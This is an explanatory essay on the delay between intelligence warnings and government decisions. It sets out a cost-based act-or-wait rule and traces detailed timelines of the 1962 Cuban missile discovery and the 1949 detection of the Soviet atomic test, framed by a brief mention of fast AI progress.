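# How long governments take to act on intelligence warnings: past security crises and fast AI progress

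## What is being timed when a government responds to a warning?

In intelligence work, a warning is a judgement, passed to someone who can act, that a harmful event may be coming. Governments have often received good warnings and still been unprepared for the event. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) counted Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars among the cases in which leaders missed chances to react. A government may respond days, months or sometimes years after the first sign of danger, and officials spend that time gathering evidence, arguing over it, passing it upwards and deciding. Some analysts now ask whether a government could complete these steps fast enough if a rival's artificial intelligence project suddenly pulled ahead.

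A correct warning has value only if there is still time to act on it. Cynthia Grabo, a US government intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who specialised in warning from 1949, observed in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that a correct forecast of an offensive does not save troops if their commander ignores it. Even three hours' notice, she wrote, gives political leaders little time to reach a new decision and carry it out. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, likewise states as a principle that a warning must leave time both to make a decision and to carry it out.

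### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is warning that a kind of threat is real and growing, without a time or place. It informs general preparedness, such as contingency plans and spending on defences, well before anyone can identify a specific plot. Tactical warning is warning that a particular attack or event is near, with some indication of when, where or how. It lets a government prevent that attack or event, or limit the harm. These definitions are close to those of Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's school for analysts, who also distinguished the two uses.

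Davis doubted that any service could prevent every tactical surprise, because attackers learn from past attempts just as defenders do. He therefore took seriously the argument that a well-prepared government with no notice of an attack may limit the damage better than an unprepared one that is warned.

Grabo complained that strategic warning has no single accepted definition, and she preferred to reserve tactical warning for what a front-line commander or radar operator learns once the attacking forces are moving. Proctor would drop both terms, arguing that they cause misunderstanding, and would instead classify warning work by function, from scanning for new threats to persuading the people with authority to act. The distinction between strategic and tactical warning is still useful for measuring delay, because the periods that follow the two kinds of warning differ greatly in length.

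### Four stages and four dates

Responding to a warning involves four stages: collection (getting evidence), analysis (working out what it means), dissemination (getting it to those who can act) and choice (deciding what to do). A delay at any stage holds up the response, as when a gap in reconnaissance flights over Cuba in 1962 left analysts without photographs of the Soviet missile sites. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a study of how to judge warning systems, scores analysis, communication and the receptiveness of decision-makers separately, because a service can do well at one and badly at another.

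Dissemination means getting a warning recognised as well as delivered. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) describes obstacles within and between organisations that keep fragments of information apart and delay them in reaching the right people. Grabo held that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it and knows that it is a warning. An ominous phrase deep in a long factual report does not meet that test, since a busy official may read only the first paragraph.

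Four dates make it possible to compare crises as unlike as a naval raid and a nuclear test:

- First signal: the earliest report or measurement that, read correctly, pointed to the threat.
- Leaders informed: the moment when someone with authority to choose a response receives the warning and recognises it as one.
- Decision taken: the moment when leaders choose a response.
- Action in effect: the moment when that response begins to change what the adversary can do, or how much harm will follow.

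The warning-to-decision time runs from the first signal to the decision. The time before leaders know of the threat is mostly spent collecting, analysing and sharing intelligence, and the time after that is spent choosing a response. Action may follow within minutes if the decision is to raise an alert, or after months if it requires moving an army. The deadline is the harmful event itself, and the government does not know when that will happen.

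The stages overlap and repeat. Leaders who doubt a report ask for more evidence, which restarts collection, and new reports keep arriving while they deliberate. Analysts' beliefs also guide what agencies collect. Before North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, the United States had little intelligence on the North, and Grabo attributed the shortage to a prior belief that no attack would come. With so little evidence, that belief went unchallenged. Adding up four separate durations would misdescribe such a case, so the dates matter more than the stages for measurement.

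The first date is also the hardest to fix. In autumn 1950 US and allied forces were driving north through Korea towards the Chinese border. On 3 October Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if those forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the country. Chinese troops first appeared in the fighting on about 26 October. On 15 November an interagency committee in Washington reached a judgement that Grabo considered a substantial, if muted, warning of major intervention. The Chinese offensive began on 26 November. The Americans had 54, about 31 or 11 days to respond, depending on which of these events counts as the warning.

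In hindsight, 3 October looks like the best starting date. But Grabo conceded that Chinese leaders may not have made a final decision by then, and in the following weeks, as North Korean resistance collapsed and no Chinese army appeared, analysts in Washington grew more confident that China would stay out. The later dates cannot be established, because nobody halted the advance or prepared defences against a Chinese onslaught, and Grabo doubted that anyone could find out who had read the November judgement or how many had believed it.

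Inquiries after a crisis nearly always find a still earlier report that analysts had but did not use, and that may have looked unreliable or even ridiculous when it arrived. The earlier the report an investigator counts as the first warning, the slower the government appears. Any figure for the time from warning to decision therefore depends on a report that could be identified as the right one only after the outcome was known.

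### Why better evidence may not come

Officials often assume that evidence will grow clearer as an attack approaches, so a government that waits can expect a firmer warning. In *Strategic Warning*, an article from the early 1970s, Grabo found this assumption in official doctrine. A 1966 US national estimate stated that warning of a probable Soviet attack would come a few hours beforehand, if at all.

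Her objection rests on the order in which armies prepare. The preparations most visible to outsiders, such as moving large units and their supplies, begin weeks or months ahead. Once these are nearly complete, the attacker can strike more or less when he likes. The remaining steps (staff conferences, issuing ammunition, giving the final orders) involve little visible activity. New indications may therefore dwindle just before the attack, and a daily bulletin that reports only new developments will make the danger seem to be receding.

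The planned start dates of operations also change. Grabo cited a 1969 study by Barton Whaley of 162 operations with a set date. About 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent started early and 51 per cent started on schedule. Bad weather and unfinished preparations caused most of the delays.

Grabo's most telling case is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. By 1 August the invading forces had largely deployed, and US analysts reached their firmest judgement, that the Soviet army was ready to invade if its leaders thought it necessary. The Soviet and Czechoslovak governments then struck a shaky political agreement. US analysts began to stress the danger less, although more Soviet units moved into Poland in the first half of the month. Grabo faulted the analysts for putting off a judgement on whether the Soviet Union would invade, apparently because they hoped for more specific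 information. Most of the last-minute indications reached them too late, and the invasion began on the night of 20 August.

From such cases Grabo ranked what analysts can know about an adversary's plans. They have a good chance of judging correctly whether he is preparing to attack. They can judge with less confidence whether he has finished preparing, with less still when he will finish, and with the least confidence the date of the attack. On this view, strategic warning is a forecast of probable attack, and leaders who wait for a forecast of imminent attack want what analysts can predict least reliably. A speaker in the Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a podcast for military planners, added that the confirmation leaders wait for is normally the attack itself.

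Grabo accepted that evidence sometimes improves. In the last week of August 1939, she noted, any newspaper reader could see that war was close. Her cases are also those of one practitioner, and nearly all concern armies, whose early preparations are large and hard to hide. They support the narrower conclusion that a government that waits for clarity needs a specific reason to expect it.

### Why leaders who believe a warning still wait

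Uncertainty accounts for only part of the delay. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, treated the gap between warning and response as a separate problem. They argued that early warning is necessary for prevention, but that a leader who takes a warning seriously must still decide what to do, and the options are often unwelcome. They may cost money, provoke the adversary or require the leader to abandon a policy to which he has tied his reputation. Putting off the decision avoids these consequences for the moment, and the leader can justify the delay by asking for more information.

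Other writers describe the same reluctance. Betts noted that Stalin had abundant warning of the German attack of June 1941 but believed he could avert it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, the article behind the podcast, cites research by Borer, Twining and Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They argue that in all three cases US intelligence produced clear warning, but presidents and defence chiefs largely failed to recognise it because it conflicted with the policies they were pursuing. Korea in November 1950 fits this pattern, since acting on the committee's judgement would have meant stopping an advance that seemed to be winning the war.

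It is easy to call all such delay a failure. Some of it is sensible, and a simple rule helps to tell which.

### The act-or-wait rule

Suppose that a protective measure costs C whether or not the threat is real, and that it averts a loss of L if the threat is real. Let p be the probability that it is real. Acting costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper course when p × L is greater than C, which is to say when:

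p > C/L

With C = 10 and L = 200, the threshold is 10/200, or 5 per cent. At a probability of 3 per cent, the expected loss from doing nothing is 6, which is less than C, so the government should hold off. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 20, twice C, so it should act. A leader who asks for proof, or even for better-than-even odds, is setting the threshold far too high.

The threshold is higher if the response is less effective. A measure that averts only half the loss saves 100 instead of 200, so the government should act only if the probability is above 10 per cent. Because late measures usually avert less than early ones, delay can weaken the case for acting even if the evidence doesn't change.

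Besides acting now or never acting, a government can wait, learn more and act later. Suppose the threat has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a month's delay will settle whether it is. There is a 90 per cent chance that it is not, in which case waiting saves the government the 10 it would have spent on a response, an average gain of 9. But if the threat is real, there is a chance, k, that by the end of the month it will be too late to respond. The government would then lose 200 instead of spending 10, so waiting adds an average loss of 0.1 × 190 × k, or 19k. Waiting is better on average if 19k is less than 9, which means k must be below about 47 per cent.

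Waiting can therefore be justified even when the probability of the threat is well above the 5 per cent threshold, provided the evidence will improve and the response will probably remain available. When the threat is as likely as not, the gain from waiting falls to 5 and the expected loss rises to 95k, so delay is the worse choice if k, the chance that the response closes, is above roughly 5 per cent. If no new evidence arrives during the month, as in the situation Grabo described, waiting gains nothing and still risks losing the response.

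Nobody in a crisis knows these quantities precisely, and acting can change p itself, by deterring an attack or, as Stalin feared, by provoking one. The rule also counts losses to the country, while the person deciding may face different ones. A former US intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, argued that an official who acts on a mistaken warning suffers visible personal consequences, while the blame for failing to act on a correct one is spread across predecessors, colleagues and the institution. If an official bears the full 10 for a needless alert but feels only 40 of the 200 for a missed attack, his own threshold for acting is 25 per cent. When the probability of an attack is between 5 and 25 per cent, he therefore has reason to wait even though the country needs him to act.

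### False alarms

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not come, or that would not have come. The second half of the definition covers cases in which a government responds and nothing happens, and often no one can tell whether the response deterred an attack or there was none to deter. Davis listed the memory of such episodes, and the cost of defences that might prove unnecessary, among the reasons officials reject or delay action even on sound tactical warning.

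A government that follows the act-or-wait rule will have many false alarms. If it responds to twenty separate threats, each with a probability of 5 per cent, on average nineteen of its responses will be unnecessary. It will still break even, because it will have spent 200 to avert one loss of 200. Frequent false alarms are therefore poor evidence of bad judgement when a response costs so much less than the loss it might avert.

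Needless alerts also do harm by making the next warning less credible. If each one does another 5 units of harm this way, the threshold in the example rises from 5 to about 7 per cent. Whaley's study, as Grabo reported it, found that surprise became more likely as the number of earlier false alerts grew.

Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy chief of German counter-intelligence, told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin nearly every date that Hitler set for his attack in the west, from 12 November 1939 onwards. Hitler is said to have postponed the attack 29 times. Most of Oster's warnings accurately described real plans, but each postponement made him look less reliable. When he gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May 1940, the Dutch did not put their forces on alert. The Belgians had also received repeated warnings, but they did put their forces on alert.

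Such disbelief is sometimes reasonable. For at least a year before June 1950, roughly one report a month had named a date for a North Korean attack. Grabo saw no reason why analysts should have given the June report more weight than the rest, since the sources were doubtful and the other side may have planted many of them. But analysts had no earlier judgement that an attack was likely, which would have given them a reason to look harder at the troop movements they took for exercises.

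Fear of raising false alarms also changes what analysts are willing to write. In October 1969 US analysts began to forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos in their warning reports. After eight weeks they dropped the forecast, which they still thought was right, because their readers had started to question it. They renewed it in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February, four months after the first prediction. When a similar build-up began in October 1971, the analysts again forecast major attacks but mostly avoided calling them imminent. The North Vietnamese struck in mid-December, with almost no tactical warning, and drove the Laotian government's forces from the area within days.

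## How long did it take to find the missiles in Cuba and choose a reply?

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. A US spy plane photographed them on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade to stop further weapons shipments on 22 October, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Declassified records give dates for almost every step on the American side, so we can measure fairly closely how long collection, analysis, dissemination and choice took.

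The count below starts with a letter in secret writing from one of the CIA's Cuban agents, which pointed to the area where the missiles were later found.

| Date in 1962 | Event | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Agent's report | 0 |
| About 15 September | CIA apparently receives it | 8 |
| 18 September | CIA circulates it | 11 |
| 1–3 October | Analysts ask for photographs of the area | 24–26 |
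| 9 October | Kennedy approves a flight | 32 |
| 14 October | Aircraft photographs the sites | 37 |
| 15 October | Interpreters identify the missiles | 38 |
| 16 October | Kennedy learns of them | 39 |
| About 20 October | Kennedy chooses a naval quarantine | 43 |
| 22 October | Kennedy announces it | 45 |
| 24 October | Quarantine takes effect | 47 |

The US government took 45 days to get from the agent's report to an announced response: 32 to approve a flight, 5 to fly it, 2 to tell President Kennedy what it had found and 6 to announce the response. Kennedy made his choice two days before he announced it, so the time from warning to decision was about 43 days. He knew about the missiles for only the last four of those 43 days.

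### McCone's suspicion

John McCone, the director of the CIA, raised the possibility of missiles four weeks before the agent wrote. On 10 August he told senior officials about a surge of Soviet equipment and personnel into Cuba. He speculated that the unidentified cargo might be electronic gear for use against the launch site at Cape Canaveral, or military equipment that could include medium-range ballistic missiles. He repeated the warning on 21 August and gave it to Kennedy in person on each of the next two days. *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis 1962* (McAuliffe, 1992) includes McCone's own chronology of these warnings.

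McCone had no reliable sighting of a ballistic missile. He argued from Soviet motives, according to Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, a study published in the CIA's journal. McCone reasoned that the Soviet Union knew it was behind in nuclear missiles, so Khrushchev would probably try to correct the imbalance.

On 29 August a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, photographed eight sites under construction in western Cuba for the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile. An SA-2 had brought down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. McCone concluded that the Soviets meant to stop American aircraft from seeing whatever arrived next. Nearly everyone else saw a defensive weapon that Moscow had already given to other client states. The photographs fitted both readings. McCone was right about the nuclear missiles but wrong about the purpose of the SA-2s, which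 the Soviets had sent to protect the nuclear missiles from air attack. Khrushchev was relying on camouflage to hide them.

McCone was also a poor advocate. He was a conservative Republican in a Democratic administration, and in August he had proposed faking a provocation against the US base at Guantánamo as a pretext for overthrowing Fidel Castro. He left on 23 August to get married and spent most of the following month on honeymoon in France, sending warnings by cable. In one, on 16 September, he suggested that the Soviets might pack their equipment so that a missile unit could be ready within hours of clearing a site and pouring a concrete pad, in which case the United States might see no preparations.

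Three days later the intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate. They accepted that missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but judged that putting them there would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy. McCone cabled an objection on 20 September. His staff passed it to the analysts, but the agencies had already endorsed the estimate and did not change it. Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA board responsible for such estimates, later argued that McCone could not have prevailed even if he had been in Washington, because the other agencies and the president's most trusted Soviet experts would have opposed him. Holland thinks McCone's presence would still have had more influence than his cables did.

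Counting from McCone's suspicion on 10 August would put the announcement 73 days after the first warning instead of 45. But a CIA review later concluded that a U-2 could not have found evidence of ballistic missiles before 17 or 18 September, when recognisable missile equipment reached the area of San Cristóbal, west of Havana.

### The meeting of 10 September

The discovery of SA-2 sites in Cuba strengthened McCone's suspicion but also made further flights over the island more dangerous. A second flight, on 5 September, found more sites. On 30 August another U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin, and around 8 September a U-2 with a Taiwan-based pilot was lost over China. The State Department had long disliked flights over other countries' territory, and the White House now shared its unease.

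On the morning of 10 September, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sent three questions to the committee that chose U-2 targets and gave it half an hour to reply. He asked how important it was to fly over Cuba, how much the agencies would lose by photographing the island at an angle from offshore, and whether anyone planning the missions wanted to provoke an incident. He also withdrew approval for the month's remaining flight. That evening the main officials met in his office.

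The CIA wanted a long flight over central and eastern Cuba to look for more SA-2 sites and to photograph an unidentified installation at Banes, near the eastern end of the island. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that losing an aircraft would bring condemnation abroad and demands at home for an invasion while he was trying to negotiate over Berlin. He also had a legal concern that losing an aircraft that crossed Cuba and followed the coast on the same mission would weaken the American claim to fly freely in international airspace. Bundy sided with Rusk, but Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wanted the overflights to continue and taunted Rusk for timidity.

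McCone was away, so his deputy, General Marshall Carter, spoke for the agency, though he lacked McCone's standing. Carter accepted a compromise that replaced the single long flight with four shorter ones. Two would stay over international waters, and two would briefly cross Cuban territory away from known SA-2 sites. Kennedy approved the plan the next day.

Rusk and Bundy were cautious about flights over Cuba partly because they believed that the CIA and the military had trapped Kennedy into the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. They suspected that some officials would welcome a lost aircraft as grounds for another invasion. Most Soviet specialists also thought missiles were unlikely, so the risk of a flight seemed greater than the risk of missing them.

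The decision was weak because it cut off evidence that might have corrected those assumptions. On 19 September, Carter told the heads of the other agencies that without intelligence collection the president would never know when he had to decide. He asked for the restrictions to be reconsidered the next day, and Rusk put him off.

### How the weather stretched the gap

The CIA normally called off a U-2 mission if forecasters expected cloud over more than a quarter of the target area. Approvals were hard to get and the agency had few aircraft, so it did not want to waste a flight. But the rule worked badly with the new plan, which replaced one long mission with four, because each of the four needed its own spell of clear weather in a season of storms. Kennedy also expected the CIA to finish the approved missions before it asked for more.

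A CIA memorandum of February 1963, in McAuliffe's collection, records the weather forecasts day by day. The agency postponed a flight planned for 16 September and then cancelled it. On 17 September an aircraft took off for the Isle of Pines, south of the main island, after a good forecast, but the weather worsened and it brought back no usable pictures. The agency cancelled another mission between 18 and 21 September. Flights along the four approved routes produced photographs on 26 and 29 September and on 5 and 7 October, which showed more SA-2 sites but no ballistic missiles. The last of these flights took place 26 days after Kennedy's approval.

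According to the memorandum, weather alone delayed the completion of this coverage. That may be true of the four routes, but none of them crossed the San Cristóbal area, so the CIA would have missed the missiles even if perfect weather had let it complete the plan in September.

The flight the agency had originally wanted would not have found the missiles either, since it was meant for central and eastern Cuba. The restrictions did harm later in the month. Earlier in 1962, U-2s had flown the length of the island and back about twice a month, and Carter had gone into the meeting hoping for an additional long mission before the end of September. If the earlier flights had continued, one might well have crossed western Cuba after the missile equipment arrived, weather permitting. Historians can therefore only guess how many days the decision of 10 September delayed the discovery, but the delay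 was at most about four weeks, from the arrival of recognisable equipment to its identification on 15 October.

### From the agent's letter to an approved flight

The agent described a guarded estate in the hills near San Cristóbal, where he believed very secret work involving missiles was under way. Spies in Cuba had to send their reports in secret writing, which took days to arrive. The CIA appears to have received this one on 15 September, and it distributed the report on 18 September. Delivery and processing therefore took up 11 of the 32 days between the agent's letter and Kennedy's approval of a flight. Recognisable missile equipment arrived ten days after the agent wrote, so an aircraft sent immediately would probably have found nothing conclusive.

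Analysts had good grounds for doubting such reports. Richard Lehman, a CIA officer who reviewed the agency's performance in November 1962, found 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962 in its files, all of them false or misreadings of something else. In September 1962, the agency circulated 882 reports on events inside Cuba. Most untrained observers could not tell an anti-aircraft missile from a ballistic one, and the many real SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles on the island added to the difficulty.

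In mid-August the CIA had told its analysts not to publish anything about missile bases until photographic interpreters had checked it. This was a sensible rule after so many false reports. From September, however, the interpreters had no new photographs of western Cuba to check against, and the agency had largely stopped asking for flights that could provide them.

Two accounts from Cuban refugees helped break this circle. One refugee had seen a convoy in Havana on 12 September and identified its cargo as SS-4s, a type of Soviet ballistic missile. The CIA circulated his account on 21 September. The other had seen a convoy heading towards San Cristóbal on 17 September, and the agency received his report ten days later. Analysts decided both men had probably seen the same convoy, and between 1 and 3 October they drew up a formal request for photographs of the area. Lehman credited the refugees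 with triggering the request, while Holland gives more weight to the agent's letter, which supplied coordinates.

The CIA and the White House distrusted each other, and CIA officers feared that policymakers would dismiss the evidence as the work of an agency looking for a fight. So in late September the officers showed their map to a colonel from the Defense Intelligence Agency and asked him to send the request up through his own organisation.

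McCone, who had returned to Washington on 24 September, was also pressing for flights, but because he objected to the restrictions on principle. He learned how little the aircraft had covered when the head of the photographic centre showed him a map. On 4 October he told the group overseeing covert operations against Cuba that nobody had photographed the western end of the island for over a month. A heated argument followed over whether anyone had restricted the CIA. The group had never issued a written ban, but the agency had stopped proposing flights that it expected the White House to refuse.

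The next day Bundy told McCone that he did not think the Soviets would go so far. McCone accepted that many intelligence officers, perhaps most, agreed with Bundy. McCone himself thought missiles were probable, and he added that the United States could not take the chance. This second argument, which is the reasoning behind the act-or-wait rule, did not depend on his own estimate of the odds.

At a meeting on 9 October an Air Force colonel put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six. Kennedy approved one short flight across western Cuba, with more to follow if the SA-2s did not fire. Accounts of the flight's purpose differ. *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012), the National Security Archive's day-by-day guide to declassified papers, describes notes by Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, on a White House meeting that day to approve flights to verify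 reports of missiles. McCone later denied that suspicion of missiles had determined the route. The CIA memorandum could reconcile the two accounts, because it describes a test of the SA-2 sites on a route that planners drew to include the suspect area.

The 32 days therefore included more than one report's passage through the bureaucracy. By 9 October the refugees had supported the agent's account, the four approved flights were finished, and McCone had been back for two weeks. Any of these may have mattered more than the letter.

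### From the photographs to the president

The flight took place five days later. Weather forecasts were bad from 10 to 13 October. In the same week the government transferred the mission from the CIA to the Air Force, because the cover story would be slightly more believable if an Air Force pilot were shot down. The new pilot needed training on the CIA's version of the aircraft. On 14 October Major Richard Heyser crossed western Cuba in six minutes and took 928 photographs.

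Interpreters took about six hours to find the missiles in the film. It reached the National Photographic Interpretation Center in Washington just before 10 a.m. on 15 October, according to NGA's *13 Days Over Cuba*, a history by the US agency that now does this work. By 4 p.m. the interpreters had identified medium-range ballistic missiles by comparing the images with photographs from military parades in Moscow and with technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the United States and Britain. Senior officials heard that evening, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, let the president sleep and told him the next morning.

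Kennedy lifted the restrictions on U-2 flights the same day. Less than a week earlier, on 10 October, McCone had shown him photographs of crates that probably held Soviet bombers, and Kennedy had asked him to hold back the news until after the congressional elections in November. Kennedy also asked him to suppress any further information. McCone called this extremely dangerous, and they agreed to restrict such reports to the president's advisers.

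### Choosing the quarantine

Kennedy put the decision to a group of senior advisers who became known as the Executive Committee. Officials had already discussed on 21 August what to do if missiles appeared, including a blockade, and had worried that the Soviets would respond by blockading West Berlin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also had invasion plans and were discussing them with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara on the afternoon of 15 October, before the news reached him.

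On 16 October the options ranged from a blockade to an invasion. On 17 October Rusk set out a plan to inform key allies and then bomb the missile sites. The Joint Chiefs also wanted an early air strike. Gilpatric at first favoured protesting to Castro and Khrushchev, then declaring war on Cuba and blockading it if their replies were unsatisfactory. According to the National Security Archive's reconstruction of the discussions, the air strike was still gaining support on 18 October.

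The main argument against bombing was that it would not end with one raid. Gilpatric reasoned that the United States would have to strike again to stop the Soviets replacing the missiles, and might have to land troops. The raids would kill Soviet technicians, and Khrushchev would feel forced to respond in kind. A blockade was easier to defend legally and left room for negotiation. Gilpatric already thought the United States might end up trading away its own missiles in Turkey. McNamara suggested on the same day that it might have to give up at least its missiles in Turkey and Italy.

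Gilpatric listed the drawbacks of a blockade. It would be slow and difficult, could make the United States look indecisive, and might leave Castro in power. It would also do nothing directly about the missiles already in Cuba. On 19 October the Joint Chiefs pressed Kennedy for military action, but a later meeting at the State Department moved towards what some called a defensive quarantine, a blockade limited to offensive weapons. The head of the Navy thought a blockade was against the country's interests.

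By 20 October most of the civilian advisers had agreed on the quarantine, and Kennedy accepted it. The date of his decision is approximate because he kept the option of an air strike open. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the strike told Kennedy he could not promise to destroy every missile, and Kennedy kept to the quarantine.

Four days was a short time for such an important choice, but the advisers had an estimate of their deadline, which leaders facing a warning seldom have. Absher (2009), a CIA analyst who worked on the Cuba estimates, explains in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* that Penkovsky's manuals let the agencies work out when each site would be ready to fire. The committee could therefore judge how long it could debate. The Soviets did not know that Washington had found the missiles, so the committee could deliberate without a public demand for action.

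Kennedy told his allies after he had decided how to respond. The CIA had briefing notes for foreign heads of government ready on 21 October, and American envoys met the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada the next day, hours before the speech. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, told President de Gaulle in Paris that he had come to inform him, not to consult him. Because Kennedy did not ask for the allies' agreement, notifying them added almost no delay.

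Kennedy sought formal support from the Organization of American States, the regional body for the Americas. US intelligence agencies had judged in September that most Latin American governments would expect the United States to remove an offensive base in Cuba by whatever means were necessary. On 23 October the organisation's council backed the quarantine by 19 votes to none, with one abstention. Kennedy signed the proclamation that evening, and the quarantine took effect the next morning.

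### Would an earlier discovery have mattered?

Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the crisis, argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier in October would not have changed the situation Kennedy faced, which implies that the gap in photography did little harm. Holland replies that Garthoff chose the wrong comparison. He argues that the missiles were found barely in time, so the more important question is what would have happened if they had been found a week to ten days later. More cloud, a mechanical fault or a little more caution in the White House could have caused such a delay. The first photographs would then have shown missiles that analysts already judged capable of launch. Kennedy would also have had less time before the elections of 6 November, and might have had to accept worse terms.

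The dates support Holland's premise. On 20 October the CIA estimated that the most advanced site, at San Cristóbal, could already be fully operational. According to NGA, five sites were fully operational by 27 October. If the interpreters had first seen the missiles between 22 and 25 October, Kennedy would have learned at the same time that the missiles were there and that they might be ready.

It is harder to say what Kennedy would have done. He kept to the quarantine after the estimate of 20 October, and he still did not order an attack on 27 October, when several sites were ready and an SA-2 had shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Operational missiles might even have strengthened the case against bombing, since any that survived could have been fired. But support for an air strike was strong in the first three days, and Kennedy and his advisers might have settled on one if they had believed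 they had no time to argue.

Garthoff's claim is also plausible, because the committee would have faced much the same choices with another week and needed only four days to agree on one. But officials who played down the gap after the crisis had an interest in doing so. Robert Kennedy suggested on 22 October that earlier flights could not have detected the missiles until the last ten days or two weeks, and McCone later testified that earlier photographs would probably not have been definitive. Holland regards this as a cover story that McCone went along with out of loyalty and ambition.

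The two historians may both be right, because they are answering different questions. An extra week helps little if leaders already have enough time to deliberate, but losing a week may leave them with no time at all. Kennedy had little time to spare in October 1962. The CIA judged that the first site might be ready five days after the interpreters identified the missiles, and he settled on the quarantine on that fifth day.

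## How long did it take to confirm the first Soviet atomic test and answer it?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American scientists spent more than two weeks working out whether radioactive dust over the Pacific came from a Soviet bomb. This was much slower than in October 1962, when interpreters recognised the missiles in Cuba from photographs in about six hours. President Harry S. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949, and 130 days later he decided in favour of a hydrogen bomb, the most disputed part of the American reply.

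The count below starts with the first radioactive filter.

| Date | Event | Days since the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | Soviet test | −5 |
| 3 September | Aircraft filter sets off an alert | 0 |
| 7 September | Laboratory finds products of nuclear fission | 4 |
| 9 September | CIA director sends Truman a cautious note | 6 |
| 19 September | Expert panel accepts that it was a bomb | 16 |
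| 23 September | Truman announces the test | 20 |
| 19 October | Truman approves more bomb production | 46 |
| 30 October | Scientific advisers oppose the hydrogen bomb | 57 |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman decides in favour of it | 150 |
| 14 April 1950 | Officials complete the policy review NSC 68 | 223 |
| 30 September 1950 | Truman approves NSC 68 | 392 |

### Filters on weather aircraft

Nobody was watching for Soviet tests in April 1947, when Lewis Strauss, a member of the civilian commission that ran the American nuclear programme, the Atomic Energy Commission, raised the matter. That September General Dwight Eisenhower, the army's chief of staff, gave the air force the job of detecting them. In December an advisory panel under Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime work on the bomb, seriously doubted that anyone could do it. Oppenheimer expected the debris from an explosion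 high in the air to consist of particles too small to catch. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, a chemist at Tracerlab, a young Boston maker of radiation instruments, calculated that the vaporised metal would condense into larger grains. American tests in the Pacific in spring 1948 proved the chemist right.

By spring 1949 weather aircraft were flying regular routes from Alaska to Japan and the North Pole with paper filters mounted outside. The crews changed the paper every three hours, and technicians measured its radioactivity after the aircraft landed. The air force had recently lowered the threshold for an alert from 100 counts a minute to 50. On 3 September a filter paper from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave 85 counts a minute, and a second from the same aircraft gave 153, according to Northrup and Rock, two insiders who described the episode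 in the CIA's journal.

This was the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes and volcanic eruptions had caused the other 111, according to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive. The air force still treated every alert as a possible test, whereas the Dutch had learned to ignore Oster's warnings after repeated false alarms. Checking an alert took only some laboratory work and a few extra flights, and the false alarms gave Tracerlab's chemists practice.

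A panel at the Defense Department's research board had recommended cutting the detection system's research, and by 16 September, while aircraft were still gathering debris from the Soviet test, the board had ordered a halt to further spending. The programme's managers persuaded the board's chairman to withdraw the order.

### What each check added

Over the holiday weekend after the alert, staff in Alaska measured how fast the radioactivity on the first paper was fading. The rate suggested fresh fission products, the radioactive fragments left when atoms split, and laboratory analysis confirmed this early on 7 September. The finding ruled out a volcano, but the fragments could still have come from an accident at a Soviet reactor.

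On 9 September Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, sent Truman a short note, the *Report of Surveillance* (1949). He listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet bomb plant. He noted that a volcano north of Japan had been active on 2 September. The laboratory result was already two days old, so the president got a less certain account than the scientists could have given him.

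Tracerlab did most of the analysis to determine whether the debris came from a bomb or a reactor. Each fission product decays at a known rate, so chemists can measure several of them and work out the day each one formed. In a bomb they all form at the same instant, whereas a reactor makes them over weeks or months. The products on the filters had all formed on the same day. One test needed a reference sample that did not yet exist, so Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, made it over the weekend of 10 September and delivered it on the Monday. Tracerlab concluded that the Soviets had probably exploded a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, much like the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

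Los Alamos also analysed a sample independently and agreed that the debris came from recent fission, though its scientists could say only that it was probably no more than a month old. Air force staff had already found that some aircraft gave false readings because they had flown through debris from American tests. Contaminated aircraft could not explain the Navy's samples, which came from rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington since April.

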